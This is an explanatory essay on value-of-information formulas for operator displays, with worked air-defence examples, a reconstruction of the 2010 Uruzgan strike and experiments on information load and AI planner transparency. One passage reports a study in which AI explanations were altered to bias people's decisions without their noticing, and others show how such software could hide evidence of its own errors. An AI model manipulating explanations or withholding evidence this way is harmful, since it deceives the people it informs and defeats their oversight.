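Vista's diagnoses came from a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. The true pressure in a helium tank, for example, affects the readings of two sensors, but each reading also depends on whether its sensor is working. If one sensor reads low while everything else looks normal, the network can give a higher probability to a broken sensor than to a leak. The software sorted each reading into a category such as low, normal or high, and recalculated the probability of every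 fault whenever a category changed.

When a fault became likely enough, Vista listed the possible faults in order of probability. The first prototype put a second list beside it, ordered by urgency. The software calculated urgency by multiplying each fault's probability by the harm that delay would cause, so an unlikely fault that could destroy an engine might rank above a probable broken gauge. Clicking on a fault brought up graphs of the relevant trends. Its successor, Vista-II, also ranked the four possible actions.

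Each engine's panel stayed in the same part of the screen, so engineers always knew where to look. If the left engine developed a problem, its panel expanded from a short summary to a detailed one. A small palette of buttons, arranged like the main screen, showed green for a healthy system and flashed red for a faulty one. Engineers could click a button to change the level of detail themselves, and in Vista-II a menu let them open any display and override the automatic choices. They could also set the probability at which the detailed list of faults appeared.

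Vista-II went into service at mission control in 1993. It chose what to show with fairly simple rules, such as probability thresholds and levels of detail that experts had picked in advance. Horvitz and Barry developed the formula for its successor, Vista-III.

### The value of revealing one fact

The expected value of revealed information (EVRI) measures how much a decision improves when one more item appears on the screen. The calculation needs software that has all the data and a trusted model for interpreting them, which Horvitz and Barry call the gold standard. It also assumes that the person reading the display draws the same conclusions from the visible data as the model would.

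Suppose an air-defence operator is watching an unidentified aircraft approach her ship. Her screen shows its course, speed and departure airfield, but not that it is climbing. She can engage or hold fire. Shooting down an airliner does 100 units of harm, sparing a hostile aircraft does 60, and a correct decision does none. These numbers are invented.

The data on her screen give a 0.7 chance that the aircraft is hostile, so the expected costs are:

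engage: 0.3 × 100 = 30
hold: 0.7 × 60 = 42

She engages. If the screen also showed the climb, the chance of a hostile aircraft would drop to 0.2:

engage: 0.8 × 100 = 80
hold: 0.2 × 60 = 12

Now she holds. The last step is to score both decisions using all the data the software has, including anything she can't see. In this example, all the data together also give 0.2. Engaging therefore has an expected cost of 80, although it looked like 30 from her chair, and holding has an expected cost of 12. The value of revealing the climb is the difference:

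EVRI = 80 − 12 = 68

In general:

EVRI = C[a(S)] − C[a(S + x)]

S is the data on the screen, and x is the extra item. a(…) is the action with the lowest expected cost given the data in parentheses, and C is the expected cost of that action given all the data. Horvitz and Barry use utilities, where higher is better, so they subtract in the opposite order.

An item that doesn't change the operator's action has an EVRI of zero, however much it changes her confidence. If a fact lowered the probability that an aircraft was hostile from 0.99 to 0.7, she would still engage, so the fact's EVRI would be zero. Yet the added doubt might have led her to ask another ship for its opinion. That benefit is included in the calculation only if the list of possible actions includes asking another ship.

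EVRI can even be negative for a true and relevant fact. Suppose the operator's screen gives a 0.5 chance that the aircraft is hostile, so she holds. She then learns that fighters use the airfield it came from, which raises the chance to 0.7, and she engages. Given all the data, the chance is still 0.2, so the new fact has an EVRI of 12 − 80 = −68. This is consistent with the standard result, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) restates, that information used optimally never has a negative value because a person can always ignore it. That result averages over all the readings an item might give, while EVRI applies to one reading that the software has already seen and that can mislead the operator.

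### Subtracting the time it takes to read

The net expected value of revealed information (NEVRI) subtracts the cost of the delay while the operator reads. If the climb takes 20 seconds to read and each second costs 1 unit:

NEVRI = 68 − 20 = 48

The software should show it. If stress makes her read five times more slowly, the delay subtracts 100 units, NEVRI is 68 − 100 = −32, and the software hides the one item that would have stopped her from shooting at a probable airliner. NEVRI turns negative when reading takes longer than 68 seconds, or 3.4 times her normal reading time. A mistake in estimating her stress, which later systems try to measure with sensors, could therefore determine whether she sees the climb.

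This result depends heavily on applying the same penalty to every second of delay. Delay is dangerous if the aircraft is hostile but much less harmful if it is an airliner. In Horvitz and Barry's full version, the penalty for delay can depend on the action and the actual situation. If each second carried a penalty of 1 unit only when the aircraft was hostile, the expected penalty for 100 seconds would be 0.2 × 100 = 20. NEVRI would then be 48 even for the stressed operator, so the software would show the climb. With a flat penalty, which a designer might use to simplify the calculation, the software would leave the climb out.

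How an item is shown also matters. An upward arrow might take two seconds to read, or ten under stress, which would give a NEVRI of 58 at the flat rate. So before hiding a useful item because it is slow to read, a designer should look for a quicker way to show it, such as the altitude graph in the Navy's prototype.

### Predicting what the operator will do

EVRI and NEVRI assume that the operator will draw the right conclusion from what she sees. The expected value of displayed information (EVDI) drops this assumption and uses the probability that she will take each action. Suppose she heeds the climb with probability q and otherwise engages as before. Without the climb, the expected cost is 80. With it, including 20 seconds of reading, the cost is:

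12q + 80(1 − q) + 20 = 100 − 68q

EVDI = 80 − (100 − 68q) = 68q − 20

EVDI is positive only if q is above about 0.29. If she has a one-in-four chance of heeding the climb, EVDI is −3 and the software hides the item. Training or a clearer label may be a better remedy, since either could raise q, but the formula compares only showing the item with not showing it. If reading takes her 100 seconds at the flat rate, EVDI is 68q − 100, which is negative even if she is certain to heed the item.

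The Vista team tried to estimate such probabilities for trainee engineers. Building a model of a trainee from nothing proved difficult, so the engineers' trainers started from the expert network, deleted the distinctions a trainee would not yet know, and adjusted the remaining probabilities. The resulting model predicted what a trainee would believe after seeing certain readings. To predict actions from those beliefs, the team first tried assuming that trainees choose whatever looks best to them, and also tried assuming that they only become more likely to choose an action as it looks better.

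Horvitz and Barry thought EVDI more suitable for training and EVRI for live operations, because only experts made the live decisions and EVDI took much more work to build. Their reasoning is sound for mission control but harder to accept for a warship under attack. The air-warfare adviser on Vincennes was not a trainee, yet he passed on a false report without looking at the correct altitude in front of him.

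Displaying an item also adds little if the operator already knows it from another source, such as the voice circuit. Horvitz and Barry mention this as an extension. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, a 2025 paper, develops the idea by measuring what a piece of information adds beyond what a person's decisions already reflect.

A model of the user can be used for harm as well as good. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin trained models on the choices of 272 people in four tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. They then altered the explanations for an AI system's recommendations without changing the recommendations themselves. The explanations designed to help people improved their decisions in most of the tasks, while those designed to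 create bias made their decisions less fair. People generally didn't notice anything odd about the altered explanations. EVDI likewise optimizes for whatever target its designer sets, and an operator would have trouble telling from her screen that the target was a bad one.

### The costs are somebody's judgement

The figures of 100 and 60 in the example are judgements about how bad each mistake would be. Changing only the cost of sparing a hostile aircraft changes what the operator sees:

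| Cost of sparing a hostile aircraft | Her action without the climb | Her action with the climb | EVRI | NEVRI with 20 seconds of reading | Does the software show the climb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Hold | Hold | 0 | −20 | No |
| 60 | Engage | Hold | 68 | 48 | Yes |
| 200 | Engage | Hold | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| 350 | Engage | Hold | 10 | −10 | No |
| 500 | Engage | Engage | 0 | −20 | No |

If wrongly holding fire costs more than 400, she would engage even after seeing the climb, because a 0.2 chance of that error has an expected cost above 80, the expected cost of shooting. EVRI is then zero. Between 300 and 400, seeing the climb would change her decision, but the saving is smaller than the cost of reading it.

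A navy that had just lost sailors, as the US Navy did on the Stark, might well set the figure at 500. Engaging is consistent with that figure. But the operator would not see that the aircraft was climbing, so she would have no reason to ask whether 500 was right in this case. She could not tell whether the aircraft was flying level or a large number entered ashore had kept the climb off her screen.

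Barry and colleagues surveyed all the flight controllers responsible for monitoring the burns and used the answers to set the starting probabilities and the values in Vista-II. The values reflected what experienced controllers felt was the right response to each fault. Controllers could then use a menu to specify whether a burn was critical, whether it had to reach a minimum target and what backups remained, and the software changed the values to match. This worked for a small group of specialists who largely agreed about what they wanted. It is harder to decide who should choose the values for a weapon, because the people affected by them include the passengers.

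### When the model is wrong

All these calculations score the operator's decision against the software's best estimate. If that estimate is wrong, the software can hide the evidence that would expose the error.

Suppose the combat system has wrongly attributed to the airliner a military transponder reply from an aircraft parked at the airfield. All the data, including the false reply, give a 0.8 chance that the airliner is hostile. The data on the operator's screen still give a 0.7 chance without the climb and 0.2 with it. The software calculates an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20 for engaging now and 0.8 × 60 = 48 for holding. Revealing the climb would make her hold, so its EVRI is 20 − 48 = −28. The software hides the climb because seeing it would lead her to hold when its own calculation favors engaging. This seems the most serious objection to using the formula for a weapon, because one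 reason for keeping a person in charge is to catch the machine's mistakes.

Vista had a partial defence, because its network included the ways sensors fail. A naval version could include the possibility that a transponder reply belongs to another aircraft, but its designers would have to think of that beforehand.

They would also have to list every kind of aircraft that might appear, whereas Barry and colleagues could treat the possible engine faults and the valid responses to them as known in advance. An air-defence model that contained only "airliner" and "hostile" would have no place for a friendly helicopter with a broken transponder. The helicopter pilot's report might be the most useful information available, but the software could not count it as evidence of a friendly aircraft. An enemy pilot may also deliberately fly like an airliner, a problem that does not arise with rocket engines.

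Vista-II could stop updating its diagnosis once a fault's probability passed a threshold chosen by the controller, a feature that would be particularly risky in air defence. It made sense for some engine faults, where the first readings pointed to the real problem and later ones suggested a different one. On Vincennes, however, the first identification was wrong, and a system that stopped updating after an early "F-14" would have kept that error on the screen.

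Horvitz and Barry recognised that their models could be incomplete or inaccurate. They wanted future software to estimate how far to trust its own diagnosis and to recognise when a person was likely to understand the situation better than it did. They reported that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista, but they did not report a controlled comparison of decisions made with and without it.

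### Too many combinations to check

The best screen is the combination of items with the highest net value, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each added item. The text panels on Vincennes held about a dozen figures, and twelve figures give 4,096 combinations for one aircraft. Thirty items give more than a billion. A modern computer could easily evaluate 4,096 combinations, but a crew watches many aircraft and the data change constantly.

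Horvitz and Barry suggested shortcuts. The software could choose among a few ready-made panels, as Vista already did, or start from a fixed core display and test whether adding a group of items would lead to a better decision. It could also test items one at a time, which is fast but can miss facts that matter only together. With the penalties in the example, the operator engages whenever the chance that the aircraft is hostile is above 0.625. Suppose the climb alone would lower that chance from 0.7 to 0.65, a civil transponder code alone would do the same, and the two together would lower it to 0.5. Each item scores zero when tested separately because she would still engage, even though seeing both would make her hold fire.

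Testing can fail in the opposite way when two items duplicate each other. If the screen has both an altitude graph and the word "climbing", removing either one changes nothing because the other remains. Software that scores each item by the effect of removing it alone would give both a zero and highlight neither.

Another of Horvitz and Barry's shortcuts ignores reading time. The software looks for the smallest set of data that would lead the operator to the action the full model recommends. The screen would be uncluttered but could be badly one-sided, because the smallest set that supports a recommendation rarely includes evidence against it. They suggested making it easy for users to request more data, but an operator might not suspect that anything was missing, like the people who read one side of the school-merger argument. The Navy's prototype avoided this problem by listing the evidence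 against each assessment.

### Highlighting items instead of hiding them

Horvitz and Barry also proposed leaving all the data on the screen and using EVRI to decide what to highlight, which they called the more conservative choice. The software could colour items more strongly as their value rose, or highlight only the top few, with fewer in more urgent situations. Of the uses they describe for the formula, this was the only one they had built by 1995, in a prototype of Vista-III.

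Highlighting is usually safer too. If the software wrongly gives the climb an EVRI of −28, a highlighting display still shows it in plain type, where the operator or someone beside her can read it, whereas a hiding display removes it. The naval test of dimming supports keeping information visible. St John and colleagues found that dimming had very little effect on which aircraft users judged to be significant threats, so the gain in speed did not seem to come from ignoring the dimmed ones. Dimming helped most with threats away from the centre of the display, and 25 of the 27 users preferred it.

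A study of hospital records gives a rough idea of how many items such software might miss. *Using machine learning to selectively highlight patient information* trained 25 models on what clinicians looked for in electronic medical records. Of the items the models picked out, 52% were relevant, and the models found 77% of all the relevant items. Reviewers thought that missing the rest would have had at most a minor effect on care in about 82% of cases. If the software only highlights, a clinician can still find the missed items on the page.

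Highlighting does not reduce the amount on the screen, though. An operator under stress may read only the coloured items, which leaves the others almost hidden from her. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) offers an economic argument for leaving some things out. It models a well-meaning adviser who informs someone for whom attention takes effort, and proves that full information is always best only if there is a single issue to consider. With several issues, the adviser can do better by holding back information on one so that the person attends to another. Captain Rogers had more than one issue to consider, since he faced gunboats and an aircraft at the same time. But the adviser in the model knows what to hold back, and on Vincennes that would have meant knowing that the aircraft mattered more than the boats.

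Horvitz and Barry suggested using the same measures to decide what to send over a slow link to someone far away. Military units in the field often depend on such links. Their operators could still check an item that the display had received and dimmed, but not one that the sender left out.

### Later versions of the calculation

Horvitz returned to the problem almost thirty years later with a less dangerous example, GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), by Mozannar, Bansal, Horvitz and colleagues, compares the time a programmer would need to write the code alone with the time needed to wait for a suggestion, check it, and then edit it or write something else. The software should show the suggestion only if it saves time overall. This is much the same calculation as NEVRI, but it uses programmers' time instead of lives and aircraft.

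Reading time was difficult to estimate. Even with records from 535 programmers, the best model explained only 13% of the variation in how long they took to check a suggestion. The researchers instead predicted whether the programmer would accept the suggestion, and they tested this method only on past records. It could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, about 95% of which programmers had rejected. It could also have hidden 53%, but programmers had rejected only 91% of those. By these figures, hiding 53% would have removed about a fifth of all the suggestions that programmers accepted. The researchers recommended a keyboard shortcut for seeing hidden suggestions.

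Two of their other findings bear on military displays. In a smaller set of records, 21 programmers had labelled what they were doing at each moment. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of the predictions from 62% to 84%, so the value of a suggestion depended a good deal on the state of the person receiving it. The researchers also found that choosing the suggestions most likely to be accepted favoured very short ones. When they gave the software the start of a correct solution to each of 164 problems, the continuation it ranked highest in at least 40 cases was a single token, a fragment about the size of a word. Acceptance was easy to count but measured usefulness poorly, and a military display that learned from what operators click on could go wrong in the same way.

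The closest modern counterpart to EVDI learns from results instead of asking experts what people would do. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information as the fall in a person's expected error when they see it. Nobody can make the same decision for the first time both with and without the information, so the researchers compare different people on the same cases. Their software then shows the information where the estimated benefit is greatest, up to a fixed limit.

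In one of their tasks, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the software could show them an AI model's answer. Always showing the answer lowered people's accuracy from 79% to 76%. Showing it only for the 30% or so of emails where the software expected it to help raised accuracy to about 81%. When the software was allowed to show the answer more often, it began showing it where it did harm, and accuracy fell slightly below the 79% people achieved without help. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that poor estimates of when information will help can make selective display worse than showing nothing, but only by a limited amount.

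They then ran live studies with 545 people, some of whom decided for themselves when to see the information. When identifying noisy images, people were right 80% of the time if the software chose when to show it and 77% if they chose themselves. On the emails there was no significant difference. People followed the AI model's answer on 96% of emails when they had asked for it but on only 85% when it appeared unasked, even though it was usually right. So in the aircraft example, q may depend on who decided to show the item.

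Learning from results avoids much of the guesswork in Vista's user models, but it needs many similar cases with known answers. Thousands of these exist for emails and photographs. An air-defence crew may go years without meeting an aircraft like Flight 655, so a navy would have to collect the decisions in a simulator, which would include only the cases someone had thought of.

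## The 2010 Uruzgan air strike: video, chat and a missing warning

On 21 February 2010, two US Army helicopters fired missiles at three vehicles in the mountains of Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, killing up to 23 people, all of them civilians. Video analysts in Florida had reported children beside the vehicles about three hours earlier. In their formula, Horvitz and Barry assume one reader and software that holds all the data. In Uruzgan, the officer who made the decision had neither the video nor the analysts' messages and relied on other people to tell him their contents.

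Major General Timothy McHale led the US military's investigation. The Pentagon released his file in 2011 after a court challenge, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, the first part of an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory. The file has more than 2,000 pages, many of them redacted, and includes a transcript of the drone crew's conversations. The third part, *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, uses the file to reconstruct the hours before the strike almost minute by minute.

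### Who could see, read and hear what

A dozen US Special Forces soldiers and about 50 Afghan soldiers and police had landed before dawn near the village of Khod to search for a bomb factory. They intercepted radio messages in which the Taliban seemed to be gathering for an attack. When three vehicles appeared a few miles to the north, flashing their headlights, the Americans suspected the vehicles were carrying Taliban reinforcements. A Predator drone followed them for the next three and a half hours.

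The Special Forces captain in charge, the ground force commander, could order a strike if he had positively identified a legitimate target that posed an imminent threat. Women or children among the passengers would be evidence that the vehicles were not such a target. He couldn't see the vehicles. The air controller, an Air Force sergeant beside him, handled the radio link to the aircraft.

| Who | What they could see or read | Whom they could talk to |
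|---|---|---|
| Drone crew, Nevada | The video at its clearest, and text chat | The air controller, by radio |
| Video analysts, Florida | The video and text chat | The drone crew and Kandahar, by chat only |
| Ground commander and air controller, near Khod | No video and no chat | The aircraft by radio, and Kandahar by satellite phone |
| Special Forces headquarters, Kandahar | The video on large screens, and text chat | The drone crew by chat, and the commander when his phone was on |
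| Helicopter crews | No drone video | The air controller, by radio |

The commander had decided not to bring a portable receiver, which would have given him both the video and the chat. He reasoned that the analysts had better screens and could interpret the pictures for him. The drone crew did not know he had no receiver, so the pilot did not realise how much his choice of words mattered.

### The children, message by message

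| Time | Who told whom | The report |
|---|---|---|
| 5:36 a.m. | Analysts to drone crew, chat | At least one child near an SUV |
| 5:38 | Analysts to drone crew, chat | Two children at the SUV |
| 5:38 | Pilot to air controller, radio | A possible rifle and "two possible children" |
| 5:41 | Pilot to air controller, radio | "Potential use of human shields" |
| About 7:35 | Night officer to day officer at Kandahar, in person | "One or two kids" |
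| 7:38 | Pilot to air controller, radio | 21 military-age males, no females, two possible children; then "early teens" |
| 7:40 | Pilot to air controller, radio | One adolescent |
| Before the strike | Briefing to helicopter crews | 21 military-age males and at least three weapons |

The first change to the analysts' wording came within two minutes. When the drone crew's intelligence coordinator read out the message about a child, the camera operator swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the analysts should have said "possible" child, and added the word himself when he radioed the controller. He later told investigators that the crew did this whenever it was unsure of an analyst's report.

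This is a defensible habit, and he called the rifle "possible" too. But the analysts had used that word for the weapon and apparently not for the children. The full chat log is not public, so the evidence for their wording comes from a sergeant at Bagram, the next headquarters up, who read the messages to investigators from a printout. None of the messages he read out called the children "possible", though he later maintained that every report of children before the strike had done so.

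At 5:40 the analysts wrote that a man had helped a child into the SUV. At about the same moment the drone crew thought they saw a scuffle in the back of the pickup, and the pilot reported possible human shields without consulting the analysts. Nobody can tell whether both groups were describing the same scene. The phrase "human shields" still allowed for innocent people in the vehicles but implied that the others were Taliban.

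At 7:38 the air controller rightly asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator answered in the analysts' place, guessing that they were about 12 years old. The analysts then agreed and soon reduced their own count to one adolescent, so the crew was not solely responsible for weakening the warning. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. According to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, a condensed Los Angeles Times reconstruction, the passengers included as many as four children under six.

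The count of 21 men and no women was incomplete, and the radio message did not make that clear. The drone's camera had a narrow field of view and was mostly trained on the leading pickup, whose passengers were all male. The women and children were in the other two vehicles. More than 30 people were travelling, so a count of 23 left out at least seven. The pilot reported "no females", when "no females seen" would have been accurate. After the missiles hit and someone asked whether the survivors were wearing burqas, the pilot objected that "they were all PIDed as males", meaning positively identified. Cockburn quotes the exchange in *Kill Chain* and reports that nobody had told the helicopter crews about children or even adolescents.

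Reports of danger tended to become more alarming as people passed them on. The commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the request reached the helicopter crews as a call to help troops already in contact with the enemy. Shortly after take-off, one crew radioed that the vehicles had "heavy weapons", although nobody had seen any.

The pilot never told the controller about a second warning. At about 7:10 the lead analyst wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far from the American troops to be moving around their flank. The drone crew replied that it was too soon to tell. One of McHale's investigators put the vehicles about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the aircraft first found them and 15 kilometres away when the missiles struck.

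### A headquarters that had the warning

The headquarters at Kandahar had the video and the chat all night but made little use of either until morning. The officer on duty had been in the job for three weeks and usually monitored eight to ten operations at once. The three more senior officers were asleep. The duty officer acknowledged the commander's reports with "Roger, copy". Nobody made an entry in the log for two hours from 5:36, when the first message about a child came in.

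His more experienced replacement fetched a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, who arrived shortly after 8:00. Cowan reasoned that if the analysts could recognise a child in such a poor picture, the child must be fairly young. He also asked for the distance to Khod and saw that the vehicles were moving away. He advised against a strike, and the headquarters decided to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles.

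Nobody warned the ground commander. His satellite radio was probably off to save its batteries, so Kandahar would have had to send a chat message to the drone crew, who would have radioed the controller to ask the commander to switch on his phone. Meanwhile, new intercepts had convinced him that the Taliban were surrounding his force. He testified that he told Kandahar between 8:20 and 8:30 that he was about to order the attack. The investigators found no record of this report, and the day officer insisted that the headquarters would have stopped him if it had known. The helicopters received clearance to fire at 8:43.

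Sources differ on the number of dead. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 people killed and 12 injured. The Week reports a US count of 15 or 16 men killed and 12 people wounded, including a woman and three children, while elders from the victims' villages counted 23 dead, including boys aged three and four. The US Army paid compensation for 23 deaths, which makes the higher figure more likely.

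### Overload or expectation

Some officials later blamed information overload. The drone crew had to follow an intercom, a radio and several chat windows while pointing one camera at three vehicles. The ground commander was running a search in which his men detained 70 people, while also listening to translated Taliban messages and reports from his checkpoints. McHale found that the commander was "overly tasked".

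Overload is still a poor explanation for what happened to this warning. An overloaded crew might miss a message or read it late, but this crew read it aloud, argued about it and radioed a version of it within two minutes. The crew also had time to debate, on and off for more than two hours, whether one vehicle was a Chevrolet, a Jeep or a Ford. McHale traced the commander's burden to a lack of help from the two headquarters. The commander had too much to do and too little analysis to work with, and cutting the flow of data would not have fixed that.

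McHale put more weight on the drone crew. His report called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), and found that they ignored or downplayed signs that the vehicles were harmless. One investigator marked 19 passages in the transcript where the crew seemed disposed to confirm a target, and 13 where they modified the analysts' assessments to fit. This was nearly the reverse of automation bias, since the crew checked the analysts' reports of children very closely but scrutinized apparent threats much less.

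The crew's commanding officer replied that the grumbling had stayed on the intercom and that the air controller had been keener to attack than they were. He had a point about the controller, who radioed at 5:12, well before anyone mentioned a child, that they needed to destroy the vehicles and everyone with them. The Air Force's own inquiry also found that when the vehicles changed direction, the pilot acted responsibly by reporting their position and leaving the commander to interpret it. But the commander did not know that the lead analyst thought the vehicles were leaving. Geographical Imaginations finds merit in both sides, since other people already wanted a strike when the crew joined in, and the crew then strengthened the case for one. That seems fair, and it fits what happened to the warning better than overload does.

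### Fewer streams, or a line nobody could overwrite

Without the chat, the analysts would have had no way to report the children. Removing the video from the headquarters might have prevented one mistake. Colonel Gus Benton, the commander at Bagram, concluded from the video that the vehicles were closing on Khod and telephoned Kandahar at 8:20 to press for a strike. He had not consulted a map and had missed a symbol in the corner of the picture that showed the direction of travel. But Cowan reached the opposite conclusion from the same video.

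The intercepted Taliban messages probably did most to create the mistaken belief that the vehicles carried Taliban. The soldiers on the ground could not tell where the speakers were, yet the controller and the commander kept matching their words to the movements of the vehicles. No commander in that valley would have agreed to do without the messages, though, because there were Taliban nearby. The commander did not have the analysts' own words. A portable receiver might have supplied them, though another controller testified that these devices lost their signal behind trees and were hard to read in sunlight.

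A fixed place for the warning would have been a more direct remedy. Every screen and briefing could have included a line for civilians giving the number, time and source, with any revisions listed underneath. The first entry would have been "two children, analysts, 5:38", followed by "one adolescent, analysts, 7:40". The pilot would have been able to add his doubts but not replace the entry. The earlier entry needed to stay visible because the analysts revised their own report, and a line showing only the latest version would have read "one adolescent". The line should also have noted that the camera had mostly been on one vehicle.

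Air controllers already briefed attacking aircraft using a standard nine-line form, which included the target's description and the position of friendly troops but had no line for civilians. The helicopter crews might have benefited most from a tenth line about civilians. They stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggests that they would have taken a warning about children seriously. The commander had insisted on helicopters rather than jets because their crews could identify people better, but crews may not look for children if they have no reason to expect them.

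The line is less certain to have changed the commander's mind. He heard about "possible children" through the controller, and he told investigators that the Afghan forces he worked with included fighters as young as 12. Holder (2021) argues in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* that the people involved had already settled on a strike and were working to meet the legal requirements for it. They looked for weapons, men of fighting age and threatening movement, and explained away signs of women and children. If Holder is right, a line for civilians could have become one more requirement, which they could perhaps have met by writing "adolescent". Holder studied only this case, and Cowan is a counterexample because he treated the possible presence of children as a reason to hold back. A fixed line would have worked best if it had also given someone like Cowan a quick way to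 reach the commander.

### What the military changed

General Stanley McChrystal, the US and NATO commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan announced harder training scenarios before deployment, case studies, standard terminology for use under stress, and a mobile team to train command posts in the field. Units named in the report had to retrain in reporting civilian casualties, because the two headquarters had taken about 12 hours to report the casualties from this strike. McChrystal also asked the Air Force for new guidance on using drones. None of the announced measures changed a display.

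McHale recommended banning the term "military-age male" because it had come to imply hostility, and McChrystal agreed. Army guidance in 2012 warned that "flanking" could also lead to unfounded assumptions about intent. Changing the vocabulary was sensible, since so much of the damage came from rewording, but according to Geographical Imaginations, the journalist Nick Turse found "military-age male" still in use in 2013.

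Casualty figures are little help in judging the reforms. Civilian casualties caused by US and allied forces fell by 28% in the year after July 2009, when McChrystal issued an order restricting air strikes. Most of that year came before McHale's findings, so the new training can explain little of the drop.

Later strikes suggest that hand-over problems outlasted the reforms. In April 2011 a US drone killed American troops in Helmand province. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes an operation split among four sites, with the drone crew in Nevada and an analyst in Indiana. According to the Press Herald, the analyst typed during the firefight that three people in the camera's view were friendly. Another strike killed a woman and a child, according to an Army investigation published as The Intercept's *Attachment 3-2* (2018). Before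 that strike, too, people disagreed about how many passengers were in the vehicle, and nobody passed the disagreement on.

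## Experiments that varied how much operators were shown

In a laboratory, researchers can give people the same task several times and change only what the screen shows, which is impossible with a real incident like the one in Uruzgan. The results conflict. People who received more reports about a target caught it no faster, and pilots who could see why their automation acted had a higher workload. But people choosing between plans for unmanned vehicles did better when an AI planner also showed its reasons, and their workload did not rise.

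### Nine reports were no better than one

In 2016 the US Army Research Laboratory and several partners published two experiments that used a simple command-and-control game. Players had to capture enemy targets hidden on a map of 14 by 14 squares. A new target appeared every 15 seconds. Text reports gave its possible position, and the player sent one of four units to look. A unit took three seconds to cross each square.

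In the first experiment, 24 civilian employees of the laboratory played alone, with one, five or nine reports about each target. Every report was relevant. Each had a 50% chance of being exactly right and was otherwise off by one square, so players could learn more by combining them. If one report put the target at C7 and another at C9, it had to be at C8. If errors were equally likely in all four directions, a second report of the same square raised the chance that the target was there from 50% to 80%. Combining reports could save time, because a unit that reached an empty square could need up to 21 seconds to try the four squares around it.

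Players took an average of 19.1 seconds to capture a target with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine. These differences could have been due to chance. The researchers then gave the same reports, with the same timing, to a program that combined them perfectly. It captured targets much faster with five reports than with one, though going from five to nine seemed to help less. So the extra reports contained useful information, but the players couldn't use it to capture targets faster.

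The players had to compare grid references while new ones arrived, about every two seconds in the nine-report version, and they were often still chasing earlier targets. This was probably a bigger difficulty than memory, because earlier reports stayed on the screen. A better display might have compared the references for them and shaded the most likely square on the map. The researchers had already written a program that could identify that square, but they used it only as a benchmark.

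With 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. The researchers argued that more information may not help in a real command post either, since it did not help players even under ideal conditions, with training, clear goals and no irrelevant messages. That is plausible, but experienced staff may have quick ways of combining reports that newcomers to a game lack.

Older experiments outside the military suggest that people differ in how they cope with more information. In 1990 Chewning and Harrell asked people to predict whether firms were in financial distress, using four, six or eight indicators. About a third showed signs of overload, ignoring some indicators and making less consistent predictions. In a 2009 experiment by Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Those who could request any or all of several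 kinds of forecast did worse than those who received a fixed amount, and most of them asked for more than one kind. Designers who make extra data available on request should expect some operators to request too much and others not to think of requesting any.

### A false label cost more than extra text

In the army laboratory's second experiment, 28 pairs of students played a two-person version. The intelligence officer read the reports and marked likely positions on a shared map, and the operations officer moved the units. In some pairs each player saw only the material for their own role, along with the marks and a chat window. In the others both players saw everything.

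Seeing everything made no significant difference to how fast pairs captured targets. But players who saw everything rated their own situation awareness lower, at 3.04 on a four-point scale against 3.32, and trusted their partners less, at 3.42 against 3.76. The researchers suspected that players who could see their partner's material used it to second-guess their partner. Some operations officers sometimes acted well before their partner had marked a target and sometimes long after, and captures were slowest in the rounds with the most erratic timing. This is only a correlation, and pairs who were already struggling may have become erratic. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because seeing more may simply make a player less confident, and nobody measured whether the lower confidence was justified.

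In the pairs with separate screens, the operations officer worked from someone else's reading of the evidence, as the ground commander in Uruzgan did. But the intelligence officer's marks appeared directly on the map, where no third person could reword them. That may be why working from a partner's conclusions did little harm in the game.

The second experiment also tested labels. The reports came from two sources, one right 90% of the time and the other 10%. The screen showed these figures correctly, showed them swapped, or left them out.

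| Reliability label | Average time to capture a target |
|---|---|
| Correct | 11.2 seconds |
| None | 13.2 seconds |
| Reversed | 17.0 seconds |

Players with the reversed label took 28% longer than players with no label, even though they could have discovered the mistake when their units kept arriving at empty squares. The researchers concluded that a false label hurts performance more than a correct one helps, because the two-second advantage of the correct label was not statistically significant. A larger experiment might have confirmed that advantage. The harm from the false label is better supported, and it was larger than any effect of the amount of information shown in either experiment. A label affects how a person interprets everything from that source, much as the "F-14" tag affected how the Vincennes crew interpreted later evidence.

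### A planner that shows its reasons

Additional information helped operators in experiments on "agent transparency", or how much software shows about its own recommendations. Researchers working with the US Army divided transparency into three levels: what the software recommends, why it recommends it, and what it predicts will happen. These correspond to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

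In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested these levels with people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an AI planner recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Everyone used three versions of the display. The simplest showed the plans, the second added the planner's reasoning, and the third also showed projected outcomes and their uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, made the first choice wrong.

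People made better decisions as the display showed more, and they rated the planner more trustworthy and the display easier to use. Their workload and response time did not increase. Because the planner's first choice was often wrong, doing well depended partly on rejecting its advice.

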